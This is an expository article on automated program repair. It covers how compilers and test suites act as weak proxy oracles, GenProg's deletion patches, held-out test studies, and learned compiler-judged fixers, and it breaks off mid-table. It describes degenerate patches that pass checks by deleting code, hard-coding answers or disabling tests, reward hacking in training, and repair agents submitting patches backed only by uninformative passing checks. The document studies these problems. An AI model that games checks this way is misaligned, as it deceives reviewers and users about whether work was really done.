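# Proxy oracles and degenerate solutions in learning-based program repair

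## What can a compiler or a test suite certify about a repair?

Automated program repair tries to fix faults in programs without a human writing the fix. A repair system takes a program with a bug and a way to check whether the bug is gone, and produces a patch, a change to the source code meant to remove the bug. In most of the research, the check is a test suite, a collection of inputs each paired with the output the program should give. Some of the tests already pass and represent behaviour worth keeping, while at least one fails because of the bug.

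In their survey of program repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) reduce the core procedure to a short loop. The repair tool picks a likely location for the fault, often by looking for lines that run more in failing tests than in passing ones, and makes a candidate change there. It then runs the check on the changed program, stops if the check passes, and otherwise tries the next candidate. Because passing the check is enough to stop the loop, it can end with the bug still there.

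In software testing, an oracle is any procedure that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. A compiler or a test suite is a proxy oracle because it checks for something easier to verify than correctness. When a model proposes the patches, we call the model the fixer and the automatic check the critic.

Repair systems differ mainly in where their candidate fixes come from. Search-based systems edit the program mechanically. GenProg, the best-known early one, deletes a statement or copies one from elsewhere in the same program, and favours variants that pass more tests. A related family turns the tests into a logical formula and uses a solver to find code that satisfies it. Neural systems learn from pairs of broken and fixed code collected from the histories of software projects, then generate fixes for code outside their training data.

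The newest systems are language-model agents, which read a bug report, explore the repository, edit files and run commands until they settle on a patch. In *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) sorted 66 language-model systems into four groups: fine-tuned models, prompted models, pipelines whose steps a designer fixed in advance, and agents in which the model picks the next step. Agents complicate certification because they often write tests as they work, and so supply part of the check on their own patches.

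### A function with two tests

Suppose a function `larger(a, b)` should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. Its test suite checks that (1, 2) gives 2 and (3, 5) gives 5. The faulty function returns 1 and 3, so it fails both tests. A repair system changes `return a` to `return b`, both tests pass, and the repair loop stops.

The patch is wrong because `larger(5, 3)` now returns 3. A third test that expects 5 for this input would expose the error, as would any other test whose first number is bigger, but the suite contains no such test.

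| Version of the function | (1, 2) → 2 | (3, 5) → 5 | (5, 3) → 5 | (1, 4) → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a` (the bug) | 1, fails | 3, fails | 5, passes | 1, fails |
| `return b` | 2, passes | 5, passes | 3, fails | 4, passes |
| return 2 if `a` is 1, otherwise 5 | 2, passes | 5, passes | 5, passes | 2, fails |
| return `b` if `a < b`, otherwise `a` | 2, passes | 5, passes | 5, passes | 4, passes |

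The hard-coded version in the third row passes the test that `return b` fails, and it fails only the fourth test. Somebody could hard-code another version that passes all four.

In less artificial code, too, a patch can pass every test without fixing the bug. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller and Gao, 2021) gives the example of a function that copies *n* characters between two arrays and overruns the end when *n* is too big. The correct return value is 3 in all three of its tests. A patch that stops copying after three characters passes them all, but the function can still overrun an array shorter than three characters.

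### Four kinds of patch, as sets

Among all the changes a repair system could make to a program, let *C* be the correct patches, which give the intended behaviour on every relevant input, and let *P* be the plausible patches, which pass the available check. The overfitting patches are *P* ∖ *C*, those that are plausible but wrong. Some overfitting patches are also degenerate, meaning that they pass the check by avoiding the repair problem, for instance by deleting code, hard-coding answers or disabling a test. A wrong patch that a programmer might have written in good faith overfits without being degenerate. Deciding whether an overfitting patch is degenerate takes judgement, because the definitions of *C* and *P* do not settle it.

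Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, describe a correct patch as one that fixes the bug and only the bug. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, refine this by splitting the program's inputs into those it gets wrong and those it gets right. A patch can leave some of the wrong ones unfixed, which they call incomplete fixing, and it can break some of the right ones, which they call regression introduction. The buggy `larger` is wrong exactly when *a* < *b*. `return b` fixes all of those inputs but breaks every input with *a* > *b*, so its only defect is regression introduction. The hard-coded patch has both defects because it still gets (1, 4) wrong and also breaks (7, 3), which the original got right.

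Many papers use a more convenient standard, the reference patch, which is the fix that the project's own developers accepted. In *ComPass* (2026), for example, a plausible patch counts as correct if it is equivalent in meaning to the developers' intended fix. This standard works as long as it isn't reduced to comparing text. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed syntactically from the developers' version, with some changing a different place in the code.

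A false positive is a wrong patch that a check accepts, and a false negative is a correct patch that it rejects. A check is sound here if it has no false negatives, so that *C* ⊆ *P*. (In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call this property completeness and use "soundness" for the converse, that everything accepted is correct.) Soundness in this sense is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit which wrong patches are also in the plausible set, so even a check that accepts every patch is sound.

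Adding tests can only shrink *P* or leave it unchanged, because a patch that passes the bigger suite also passes the smaller one. If every added test is valid, *C* stays inside *P*. But no finite suite shrinks *P* down to *C* for a function like `larger`, because for any list of tests there is a patch that stores the listed answers and returns zero for everything else. Whether a repair system finds such a patch depends on the edits it can make and the order in which it tries them. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard) reports that in two search-based systems, the wrong patches that passed were typically orders of magnitude more abundant than the correct ones.

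In practice, even soundness isn't guaranteed, because a correct patch can be recorded as failing. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open*, found an easy way to check for this. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix token for token, and such a copy should pass whenever the fix lies inside the method the model rewrote. In a published archive of RepairLLaMA patches for bugs in the Java benchmark Defects4J, 10.7% of these copies are recorded as failing. Unreliable tests, broken builds and mismatches between a patch and the test machinery can all cause this.

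### What a pass establishes

A successful compile shows that the source code is a legal program under the rules this compiler enforces with these settings. The code parses, the names the compiler looks up have declarations, and in a statically typed language the types are consistent. Compiling does not run the program. Every version in the table above compiles, including the original buggy one, so for a fault of this kind compiling does not distinguish a repaired program from an unrepaired one. If the fault is itself a compile error, a successful compile shows that the error is gone, but deleting the offending line may achieve this as well as fixing it would.

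A passing test suite establishes more than successful compilation does. It shows that the program's behaviour satisfied the assertion in each test that ran, on that machine and with those versions of the supporting software. Wu and colleagues explain that whether this means the program is correct depends on which behaviours the suite covers, whether its expected outcomes are right, and what the execution environment did.

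The table shows what happens when a test suite has too few inputs, but its assertions can also be too weak. Xiong and colleagues describe a chart-drawing method that crashed on missing data, where the tests checked only that no exception occurred. A patch that made the method return at its first line, drawing nothing, passed. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call such a check a "weak proxy" in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Their examples were acceptance tests that checked only whether the program exited with code 0 and ignored its output. Many of the patches that passed in the systems they examined simply deleted functionality. The test environment can also mislead, because a test that the test runner silently skipped can look like a pass in a summary.

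One valid test that fails is enough to prove a patch wrong, but no number of passing tests proves it right. Nafis credits this point to Edsger Dijkstra.

A check can pass without showing whether the bug is still there. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that a language-model agent chose to run after it began editing, then replayed each one on the original buggy program, the agent's version and the developers' fix. They collected 3,730 checks across 110 tasks. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare across versions, 46.0% did not help tell whether the bug was present, mostly because they also passed on the buggy program. In 23.8% of the runs where the agent got no extra feedback, it submitted a patch with no stronger evidence than such checks.

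Those checks are still useful. The test that `larger(5, 3)` returns 5 passes on the buggy function, but it also catches the bad repair `return b`. A reproduction test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it gives evidence that the bug is gone. A regression test passes before the fix and should still pass after it, so a failure shows that the patch broke something. An agent that has run only regression tests has no evidence that it fixed the bug, and if it has run only reproduction tests, it can miss what its patch broke, as the repair system did when it stopped at `return b`.

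### Why there is no perfect check to use instead

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Matching the intended function is one such property, so an automatic check that always returns a verdict must be wrong about some programs, even though people can prove particular programs correct.

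In everyday practice, the main limit is that nobody has written down the right answers. A generator can quickly produce thousands of input pairs for `larger`, but each pair becomes a test only when something supplies the expected output. The difficulty of finding that output is called the oracle problem. It is trivial for `larger`, since anyone can see which number is bigger. For a tax calculator or a language interpreter, the obvious source of right answers would be a correct version of the same program, but developers who had one would not need a repair.

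Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how they approached the problem of deciding whether a program's output is correct. The largest group, 317, relied on formal specifications, and another 245 derived the answers from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program. Only 76 used implicit signals like crashes, and 56 addressed cases where no automatic oracle exists. When none of these approaches is enough, a person who knows what the program is for has to judge the output, and that person's time is expensive.

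EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, takes the expected outputs in its assertions from the program as it stands. Run on the buggy `larger`, it would assert that `larger(5, 3)` returns 5, which is correct, and that `larger(2, 7)` returns 2, which is the bug. The correct patch would fail the second assertion. Yu and colleagues conclude that such tests can protect behaviour that already works but do little to help repair the bug, because the recorded outputs are wrong on exactly the inputs that need repair.

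A partial oracle checks a relation between runs, so it doesn't need expected outputs. For example, `larger(a, b)` should equal `larger(b, a)`. An implementation that just does `return b` fails this check, but one that wrongly returns the smaller number passes.

### Four jobs for one check

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what people use the verdict for, and a check in this field can serve four purposes.

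In the repair loop, a compiler or test suite filters candidate patches. A false positive ends the search early and passes a wrong patch to a reviewer, who may well catch it. This mostly wastes the reviewer's attention, which is scarce. Of the 103 software practitioners Noller and Gao surveyed, 72% would review no more than five automatic patches. Xiong and colleagues also cite some evidence that developers given low-quality patches do worse than developers given none. A false negative discards a correct patch, which matters a lot if it was the only one the system could reach.

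The same check can also select training data. Developers gather a large pool of candidate fixes, keep those that pass, and train a model on them. A false positive, which quite possibly no human ever looks at, then becomes an example to imitate and can affect repairs of unrelated bugs. False negatives can remove a whole style of repair from the training data, which is harder to notice. Repair models trained on a compiler's pass/fail results run both risks.

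When the check is a reward, training makes the model more likely to produce attempts that the check scores highly. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) states that false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. If one accepted patch in a hundred is wrong, a training set selected in a single pass contains about one bad example in a hundred. Reward training repeats the selection, so that share can grow with each round if the wrong kind of patch is easier to produce than a real fix. This is one route to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work.

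Finally, a check can be the published success measure, in which case its errors affect what people believe about repair systems rather than the patches themselves. These errors can distort rankings because they affect some systems more than others. On bugs where both GPT-4 and the RepairLLaMA model had reproduced the developers' fix exactly, Nafis found that 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. He also tested whether any assignment of the missing correctness labels could change the winner in 16 comparisons between a learned method of choosing patches and simpler baselines. The archived labels settled 12 of them. The usual convention of counting every unlabelled patch as wrong would have declared the learned method the winner of all 16. In one comparison, 34.7 container-hours of extra testing produced no result, because tests can only mark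 patches wrong, and the two methods tied when every unknown patch was marked wrong. Re-running the developers' fix settled that comparison in 0.8 hours.

If the same tests filter candidate patches and produce the published score, every patch the system returns passes by construction, and the score cannot separate correct patches from overfitting ones. Smith, Barr and colleagues made this criticism of earlier repair evaluations in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease*. The usual remedy is to divide the tests into visible ones, which the system may use while it works, and hidden ones, reserved for judging the result. But Wu and colleagues point out that once a model has revised its patch in response to a test's result, that test no longer counts as unseen validation.

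## Why did early test-guided repair delete functionality?

The best-known early result in program repair comes from GenProg. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. The programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests in total, and a successful repair took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 in rented computing time on average. In 2015, Qi and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. Nearly all the patches that did pass their tests worked by deleting functionality.

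### How GenProg searched

GenProg uses genetic programming, a search method modelled loosely on evolution. It stores each candidate patch as a list of edits to whole statements.

1. GenProg runs the tests on the buggy program and gives each statement a weight. A statement that only failing tests run gets 1.0, one that both passing and failing tests run gets 0.1, and one that no test runs gets 0.
2. It creates a population of random patches. For each edit it picks a statement at random, following the weights, and with equal probability deletes it, inserts another statement before it or replaces it. Any new code is a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program.
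3. It applies each patch and counts the tests that pass. The tests that originally failed count double. To save time, this score uses only a sample of the tests that originally passed.
4. It picks parents, favouring high scorers, mixes the edits of each pair into two offspring, and adds one more random edit to every parent and offspring.
5. It stops if some patch passes the full test suite, and otherwise goes back to step 3.

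Two of GenProg's three kinds of edit remove the chosen statement, so its search often tries removals. GenProg also weights its edits toward statements that only failing tests run. Since no passing test runs those statements, a patch can delete them without lowering its score.

A regression test protects a feature only if it uses that feature. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues knew that a test-guided search could remove functionality. *GenProg* describes a web server that an attacker can crash by sending data with a negative stated length. One variant of the server avoids the crash by returning at once without handling any request. To reject such variants, they used a regression test that fetches the server's index page. But fetching a page doesn't run the code that receives data, so if this and the crash test were the only tests, a patch that deleted the receiving code would pass both. In practice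 they used several regression tests, and the repair they describe is a sensible one that copies a length check from another function.

The score was supposed to guide the search by rewarding patches that came closer to a fix, but with one failing test there was almost no partial progress to reward. Suppose a suite has 100 tests and the buggy program fails one of them. The program scores 99, and a patch that passes everything scores 101. If a correct fix needs two edits, a patch with only one usually still fails that test and scores 99 at best, the same as a patch that does nothing.

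Most of the 105 bugs have exactly one failing test, and Qi and colleagues argue that genetic search then easily becomes random search. They point to RSRepair, which uses the same kinds of edit as GenProg but chooses them at random. Its developers reported that it found patches faster and with fewer trials than GenProg did. A random search stops at the first patch that passes, and a deletion needs only one edit and no new code.

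### What the 55 fixes were

Qi and colleagues examined the published patches of GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a deterministic relative of GenProg. They first applied each patch and compared the program's output with the correct output on every test input. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 failed this comparison. The remaining 110 covered 18 of the 55 bugs that GenProg had supposedly fixed, so none of the reported patches for the other 37 was even plausible.

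Early test-guided repair deleted functionality because the scripts that decided whether a test had passed checked too little. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only for exit code 0, the usual sign of success, and not the image itself. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that produced wrong output.

PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behavior of the test script as well as the program under test. GenProg's test harness also discarded the part of the return value that records a crash. If a patch made the interpreter crash during a test, the harness read a zero and accepted the patch. This let in 167 wrong PHP patches, which together with the libtiff ones make up all 304. The search found these patches by making random edits, without any model of how the tests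 worked.

Only five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and they covered two bugs. For each wrong patch, the team supplied a test that the patch fails, so anyone who doubts a verdict can check it. This matters because Long and Rinard, two of the four authors, had built competing repair systems. Qi and colleagues also noticed that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program does. Without those, GenProg's results are only slightly better, with at most two correct repairs among 69 bugs.

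Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 simply removed functionality. They had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Some looked more complicated in the source code, which may be why nobody had pointed this out. A study of human programmers had found GenProg's patches at least as easy to maintain as human ones. Qi and colleagues argue that this is less surprising given that most of the patches simply remove code, and they saw no sign that anyone in the study had noticed the patches were wrong.

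| System | Bugs attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

One of the libtiff patches reopened a security hole by deleting a check against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The check mistakenly rejected something it should have accepted. The test suite had a test for that mistake, but no test in which the check needed to reject anything, so the patch could remove the check and still pass. The security hole, catalogued as CVE-2006-2025, came from an earlier version of libtiff and allowed a remote attacker to run their own code.

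Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary things like decompress a non-empty file. Deletion was more defensible for two bugs that involved errors in freeing memory, where the patches removed the code that freed it. The program then leaks memory, but it may keep running for a long time, and human developers sometimes make the same change when they can't find the real fault.

Most of the harmful patches arise when the only test that uses a feature is the one that fails. Such a test suite may work well for human developers. A developer fixing an overflow check knows what the check is for and won't delete it, so there is little reason to write a test that would catch its deletion.

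### Kali, which can only remove things

If nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches were deletions, the copying, crossover and scoring might have contributed nothing. Qi and colleagues tested this by building Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It can make an `if` condition always true or always false, insert a `return`, or delete a statement. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be related to the bug, then tries the edits on the top 500 in a fixed order, with no population or randomness, until one passes all the tests.

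Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, which is at least as good as any of the other systems. It never had more than 1,700 candidate patches to try for any bug, and it usually found a patch within tens of minutes. It also searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed a developer to specify which file to edit.

The three correct patches show that a deletion isn't always degenerate. In two of these cases, the project's developers had also fixed the bug by deleting an `if` statement.

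Qi and colleagues defend deletion patches as a way to find out where a bug is, though they say Kali's result should not be read as a recommendation to repair programs by deletion. In their comparison with the developers' fixes, 13 of Kali's 24 wrong patches changed the same line as the developers did, and another five changed the same function. Five more changed code otherwise connected to the developers' fix, for example by altering the return value of a function the fix calls. Only one, in a web server, gave no useful information.

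This is a reasonable defence, but it rests only on where the patches changed the code. Qi and colleagues didn't measure whether developers fix bugs faster when given a deletion patch. A wrong patch also does less harm if the tool presents it as a clue, but GenProg labelled its patches as repairs.

### Stronger tests left GenProg with no patches

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds on every bug for which it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches, covering two bugs, and all 13 were wrong. After they added two more tests to expose those, GenProg produced no patches.

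Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that GenProg couldn't have built the correct patches. Its edits never change a variable or an operator inside a statement. The search space of SPR, a later system from Long and Rinard with a richer set of edits, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches are also in GenProg's search space. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human developers, only 3% to 17% of which could have been assembled from lines already in the program.

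The other explanation is that the search space contained correct patches, but the search missed them because the score didn't guide it towards them. The two explanations could both be true, but the numbers better support the first. If SPR's count is roughly right, GenProg's search space contained about three correct patches and GenProg found two, so a better search could have found only about one more.

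With better tests, GenProg failed to find a patch instead of producing false positives. That was an improvement, but the tests couldn't supply a fix outside GenProg's search space. Qi and colleagues concluded that repair systems needed richer search spaces, which also bring more wrong patches, and some source of information besides the tests. Prophet, for example, learns from human fixes which patches are likely to be correct.

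### Patches meet tests they have not seen

Judging patches by hand is slow, and people can dispute the judgements. Smith and colleagues wanted a measure they could run automatically on hundreds of bugs. This required programs with two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one to grade it, which they found in a first-year programming course. Their collection holds 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, whose model solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. For each program, the instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment's description. KLEE, an automatic test generator, produced most of the other suite, which covers every branch of the instructor's solution.

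Guided by the instructor's tests, GenProg patched about 60% of the 778 versions that failed at least one of them, and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair) patched 57%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the average was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. If a program already passed most of its tests, either tool was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

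One student program, for example, was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It passed five of KLEE's six tests but failed on (2, 0, 1), where it reached the end without returning anything. Using KLEE's tests, GenProg removed one condition and added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first.

That rule is wrong, since it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8), whose median is 6. The patched function still passed all six of KLEE's tests, because the only one in which the second number is smaller than the first is (2, 0, 1), where the third number happens to be the median. It passed five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six before the repair.

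With a different random seed, GenProg produced a correct patch for the same function. The patched function returns the third number only if neither of the others has qualified as the median. Both patches pass KLEE's tests, so which one a user gets depends on the random seed.

Smith and colleagues then gave the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the guiding suite. Patches built on more tests did better on the held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear, but the number of tests explained only a small part of the difference between patches. The source of the tests mattered a lot. Patches built on KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on KLEE's, even though KLEE's tests cover every branch of the model solution.

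The students overfitted as well. While they worked, they could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what the tests were. Their final versions often failed held-out tests, and the difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant. Working towards a test count can therefore lead to overfitting even without random edits, at least among people still learning to program. The study included no experienced developers.

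Two simple remedies did little. GenProg trims its patches to the smallest set of edits that still passes, and switching this off made no difference to the held-out results. Running several patches of the same program and taking the majority answer helped only slightly, and only when the patches were poor. Changing the source of the new code seems to have helped more. *Repairing Automated Repair* (2023), a lecture that goes over this study, reports that SearchRepair, which searches for larger pieces of existing code by what they do, passed 97.2% of held-out tests. This isn't directly comparable with GenProg's 68.7%, because such figures can partly reflect which bugs a system manages to patch at all.

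### Large projects

Student exercises differ greatly from production software. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues repeated the experiment on 357 bugs from five large Java projects. They rebuilt GenProg and TrpAutoRepair for Java and added two systems that use patterns from human fixes. Par applies 12 templates based on developers' patches, and SimFix combines patterns mined from such patches with similar code in the same project.

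The tools produced patches for 10.6% to 19.0% of the bugs, far fewer than on C programs. Motwani and colleagues graded the patches with new tests generated from the developers' fixed versions, and kept the 71 bugs whose new tests covered the relevant code well enough.

| System | Bugs patched, of 357 | Patches that pass every held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 49 | 24.3% |
| Par | 38 | 13.8% |
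| SimFix | 68 | 46.1% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 44 | 19.5% |

On average, the patched programs passed about 96% of the held-out tests, while the buggy programs had passed 98.3%. Large programs do many things unrelated to any particular bug, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that the repair is good. When Motwani and colleagues took each tool's best patch for each bug, 65.0% of these patches failed to improve the program or made it worse, and 28.5% broke more tests than they fixed.

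The method has an acknowledged bias toward patches that behave like the developers' version, because the held-out tests record what that version does. A different but acceptable repair might fail some of them. Some wrong patches may also pass these tests, which biases the results in the other direction. An earlier manual check, which Qi and colleagues cite, had a similar result, finding only eight undoubtedly correct patches among 42 plausible ones for Java bugs.

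Coverage mattered less than the results on student programs had suggested. Smith and colleagues had used the size of the test suite as a stand-in for coverage. Motwani and colleagues measured the two separately and found that larger suites gave better patches, while higher coverage went with worse ones for three of the four tools, though both effects were tiny. For GenProg, each additional test was associated with an increase of about 0.02 percentage points in patch quality. Coverage records only which lines the tests run, not whether they check the results, so it was unlikely to be a good guide to which wrong patches a suite would catch. Most of these bugs also had a single failing test, which gives a search as little guidance in Java as it did in C.

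### Systems that cannot delete

Repair systems that work with a solver use neither deletion nor random edits, so they help show whether those caused the problem. Angelix, the leading system of this kind at the time, replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown and works out which values would make the tests pass. A solver then builds an expression that produces those values, staying as close to the original code as it can. With its default settings, Angelix changes only assignments and the conditions of `if` statements and loops, so it can't delete a statement, although it could still disable code by making a condition always false.

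*Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested Angelix on some of the same student programs and on programs from Codeflaws, a collection of bugs from programming contests. It counted a patch as overfitting if the patch failed any held-out test. Angelix produced 81 patches for the student programs, of which 61 overfitted (75%), and 81 for the contest programs, of which 44 did (54%). For SemFix, an older solver-based system that isn't designed to keep patches close to the original code, the rates were 90% and 68%. These are percentages of patches, whereas the 75% in the student study was a percentage of tests.

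Another median function shows how a solver can produce an incorrect patch. From the input (6, 2, 8), Angelix inferred only that two of the function's conditions had to be false, and it wrote a condition that was false for that input. This met the solver's requirements, but they were too weak to rule out an incorrect patch, and the patched function failed on (8, 2, 6). When Le and colleagues gave Angelix more tests, including that one, it found a correct patch.

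More tests didn't reliably reduce overfitting, however. When Angelix was given 25%, 50% and 75% of the instructor's tests, 84%, 94% and 78% of its patches overfitted. Angelix normally starts with two of the visible tests and adds others as they fail, but Le and colleagues also tried having it use all of them from the start. Overfitting fell from 75% to 70% on the student programs but rose from 54% to 81% on the contest programs. For the contest programs, Angelix found more patches that passed the visible tests, 126 instead of 81, but only 24 of those also passed the held-out tests, compared with 37 before. Le and colleagues suspect that the small number of tests is to blame, since a contest program has on average three visible tests and about 40 held-out ones.

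## What does a repair model learn when the compiler is its judge?

GenProg, Angelix and the other systems above start a new search for every bug and need a test suite to guide it. Compilation errors are better suited to machine learning because a compiler can quickly check any program in its language without tests, and programming courses store thousands of programs that students couldn't get to compile. Since 2017, researchers have used such programs to build learned repair systems. The first systems used the compiler only to filter a network's suggestions. Later ones also used it to choose training examples, and then to reward the model.

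### DeepFix repairs one line at a time

In *DeepFix*, Gupta, Pal and colleagues (2017) worked with C programs that students had written for 93 exercises in an introductory course. The usual mistakes were missing braces, stray commas and undeclared variables, for which compiler messages often point to the wrong place. In one program, a student left out the brace that closes the main function at line 13, and the compiler reported an error at line 18, the end of the file. The network therefore had to find the mistake as well as correct it.

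DeepFix reads a program as a sequence of tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name, a number or a semicolon. Each line starts with its line number. Rewriting a program of a few hundred tokens without a mistake would be hard for the network, so it predicts only one changed line at a time.

1. The network predicts a line number and a new version of that line. It can also insert a line, or delete one by predicting an empty line.
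2. DeepFix applies the edit and compiles the program.
3. If the compiler now reports more error messages than before, DeepFix rejects the edit and stops.
4. DeepFix also rejects the edit if the new line drops any identifier or keyword that was in the old one. Identifiers are the names of variables and functions, and keywords are words like `while` and `return`.
5. Otherwise it keeps the edit and returns to step 1. It stops when no errors remain, when the network signals that the program is fixed, or after five rounds.

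Without step 4, DeepFix would accept almost any deletion of a faulty line, because the errors on that line disappear with it. The main exceptions are lines that the rest of the program depends on, such as a declaration or an opening brace. Deletion is also the easiest edit to predict, because it has no new tokens to get wrong. On mistakes that Gupta and colleagues had planted, the network got 72% of fixes right when the new line had fewer than 10 tokens, but only 51% when it had more than 15. Gupta and colleagues explain that they use the acceptance check to stop DeepFix from deleting a faulty line entirely. The check still lets DeepFix delete a line that holds only a surplus brace, which is often the right repair.

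DeepFix fully fixed 1,881 of 6,971 student programs (27%), meaning that they compiled without errors, and partly fixed another 1,338, meaning that some of their errors were gone. The collection has no reference patches, so Gupta and colleagues couldn't compare the results with what the students had intended.

Gupta and colleagues trained DeepFix without the compiler. They took many correct programs and introduced errors into up to five lines of each, so they knew the right fix for every training example. If the compiler check later accepted a wrong fix, the mistake affected one student's program but not the network's training.

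DeepFix, which was trained on planted mistakes, fully fixed 56% of programs with planted mistakes, about twice its rate on programs with real ones. DrRepair, which Michihiro Yasunaga and Percy Liang built in 2020, narrowed this gap by planting mistakes that programmers commonly make, such as typos and wrong types. It also gave the network the compiler's error message and linked names in the message to the same names in the code. DrRepair reached 66.1% on the DeepFix programs, where success again meant compiling.

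The number of attempts affects compile rates. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) explain in *TransRepair* that DrRepair generated 50 candidate fixes for each program. When they reran it with five, 62.1% of the programs compiled.

### Break-It-Fix-It trains on what the critic accepts

Even carefully planted mistakes differ from real ones. For example, random damage removes parentheses anywhere, whereas people mostly forget them inside other parentheses. *Break-It-Fix-It* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2021) lets the critic choose the training pairs, so that they can be based on real mistakes without anyone writing the corrections.

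The critic is a function *c*(*x*) that gives 1 if the code *x* has no errors and 0 if it has some. It sorts a large collection of code into two sets, *Good* and *Bad*. A fixer *f* turns bad code into good code, and a second network, the breaker *b*, turns good code into bad. Both start out trained on planted mistakes. Round *k* of the method then has four steps:

1. *R*ₖ = {(*x*, *f*ₖ₋₁(*x*)) : *x* ∈ *Bad*, *c*(*f*ₖ₋₁(*x*)) = 1}. The current fixer attempts every piece of real broken code, and the method keeps each pair whose repaired side the critic accepts.
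2. *b*ₖ = train(good → bad) on *R*ₖ. The breaker learns from these pairs in reverse, producing the broken original from the repaired version.
3. *S*ₖ = {(*b*ₖ(*y*), *y*) : *y* ∈ *Good*, *c*(*b*ₖ(*y*)) = 0}. The new breaker damages good code, and the method keeps each pair whose damaged side the critic rejects.
4. *f*ₖ = train(bad → good) on *R*ₖ ∪ *S*ₖ. The fixer trains on both sets.

Yasunaga and Liang score the fixer on broken code held back from training:

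RepairAcc = |{*x* ∈ *Bad*ₜₑₛₜ : *c*(*f*(*x*)) = 1}| / |*Bad*ₜₑₛₜ|

Yasunaga and Liang use the same critic to select training pairs and to score repairs. A fixer that ignored its input and always returned the same tiny valid program would get 100% on this score alone. They want repairs to keep the meaning of the code, but admit in a footnote that "it is nontrivial to ensure this automatically, so we rely on the edit distance."

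For GitHub-Python, their collection of 3 million short Python snippets, Yasunaga and Liang count a repair as successful if the code parses and its edit distance from the original is less than five. Edit distance here is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one piece of code into another. They state a limit on it only for this dataset. For the C programs from DeepFix, they define success as having no compiler errors.

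| Fixer | GitHub-Python | DeepFix |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fixer | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| After two rounds without a breaker | 88.6% | 70.5% |
| After two rounds of the full method | 90.5% | 71.7% |
| The full method without the critic's checks on training pairs | 84.0% | – |

The starting fixer for DeepFix was DrRepair. For GitHub-Python, it was a network trained to repair code with random damage to one to three tokens. Such damage almost never produces some common human mistakes. The network removed a redundant pair of parentheses in only 13.8% of cases, and two rounds of training raised this to 89.4%. Extra training on planted mistakes alone barely helped.

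If code with a surplus pair of parentheses parses after a small edit, that is fairly good evidence that the repair is correct. Parsing is weaker evidence for indentation errors, because indentation in Python determines which statements belong to an `if` or a loop. A repair that indents an extra line can parse and still change when that line runs. Indentation errors make up about 40% of the test set, and accuracy on them rose from 39.4% to 85.9%.

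The version without the critic scored 6.5 points lower than the full method, so checking the training pairs makes a fixer better at satisfying the critic. But most of the improvement over the starting fixer remained without those checks. The experiment also can't show whether the checks made the repairs more faithful to what the programmer meant, because the final score depends on the same critic.

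### One misspelt variable

Suppose a student writes a C program that should print the number it reads:

```c
int total = 0, x;
scanf("%d", &x);
totl = totl + x;
printf("%d", total);
```

The compiler reports that `totl` is undeclared. The student meant `total`, but several other edits also remove the error. The faulty line has six tokens, counting the semicolon.

| Repair | Compiles | Token edits | Fewer than five edits | Keeps the line's identifiers | Prints |
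|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change both `totl` to `total` | yes | 2 | yes | no, drops `totl` | the number read |
| Delete the line | yes | 6 | no | no, drops `totl` and `x` | 0 |
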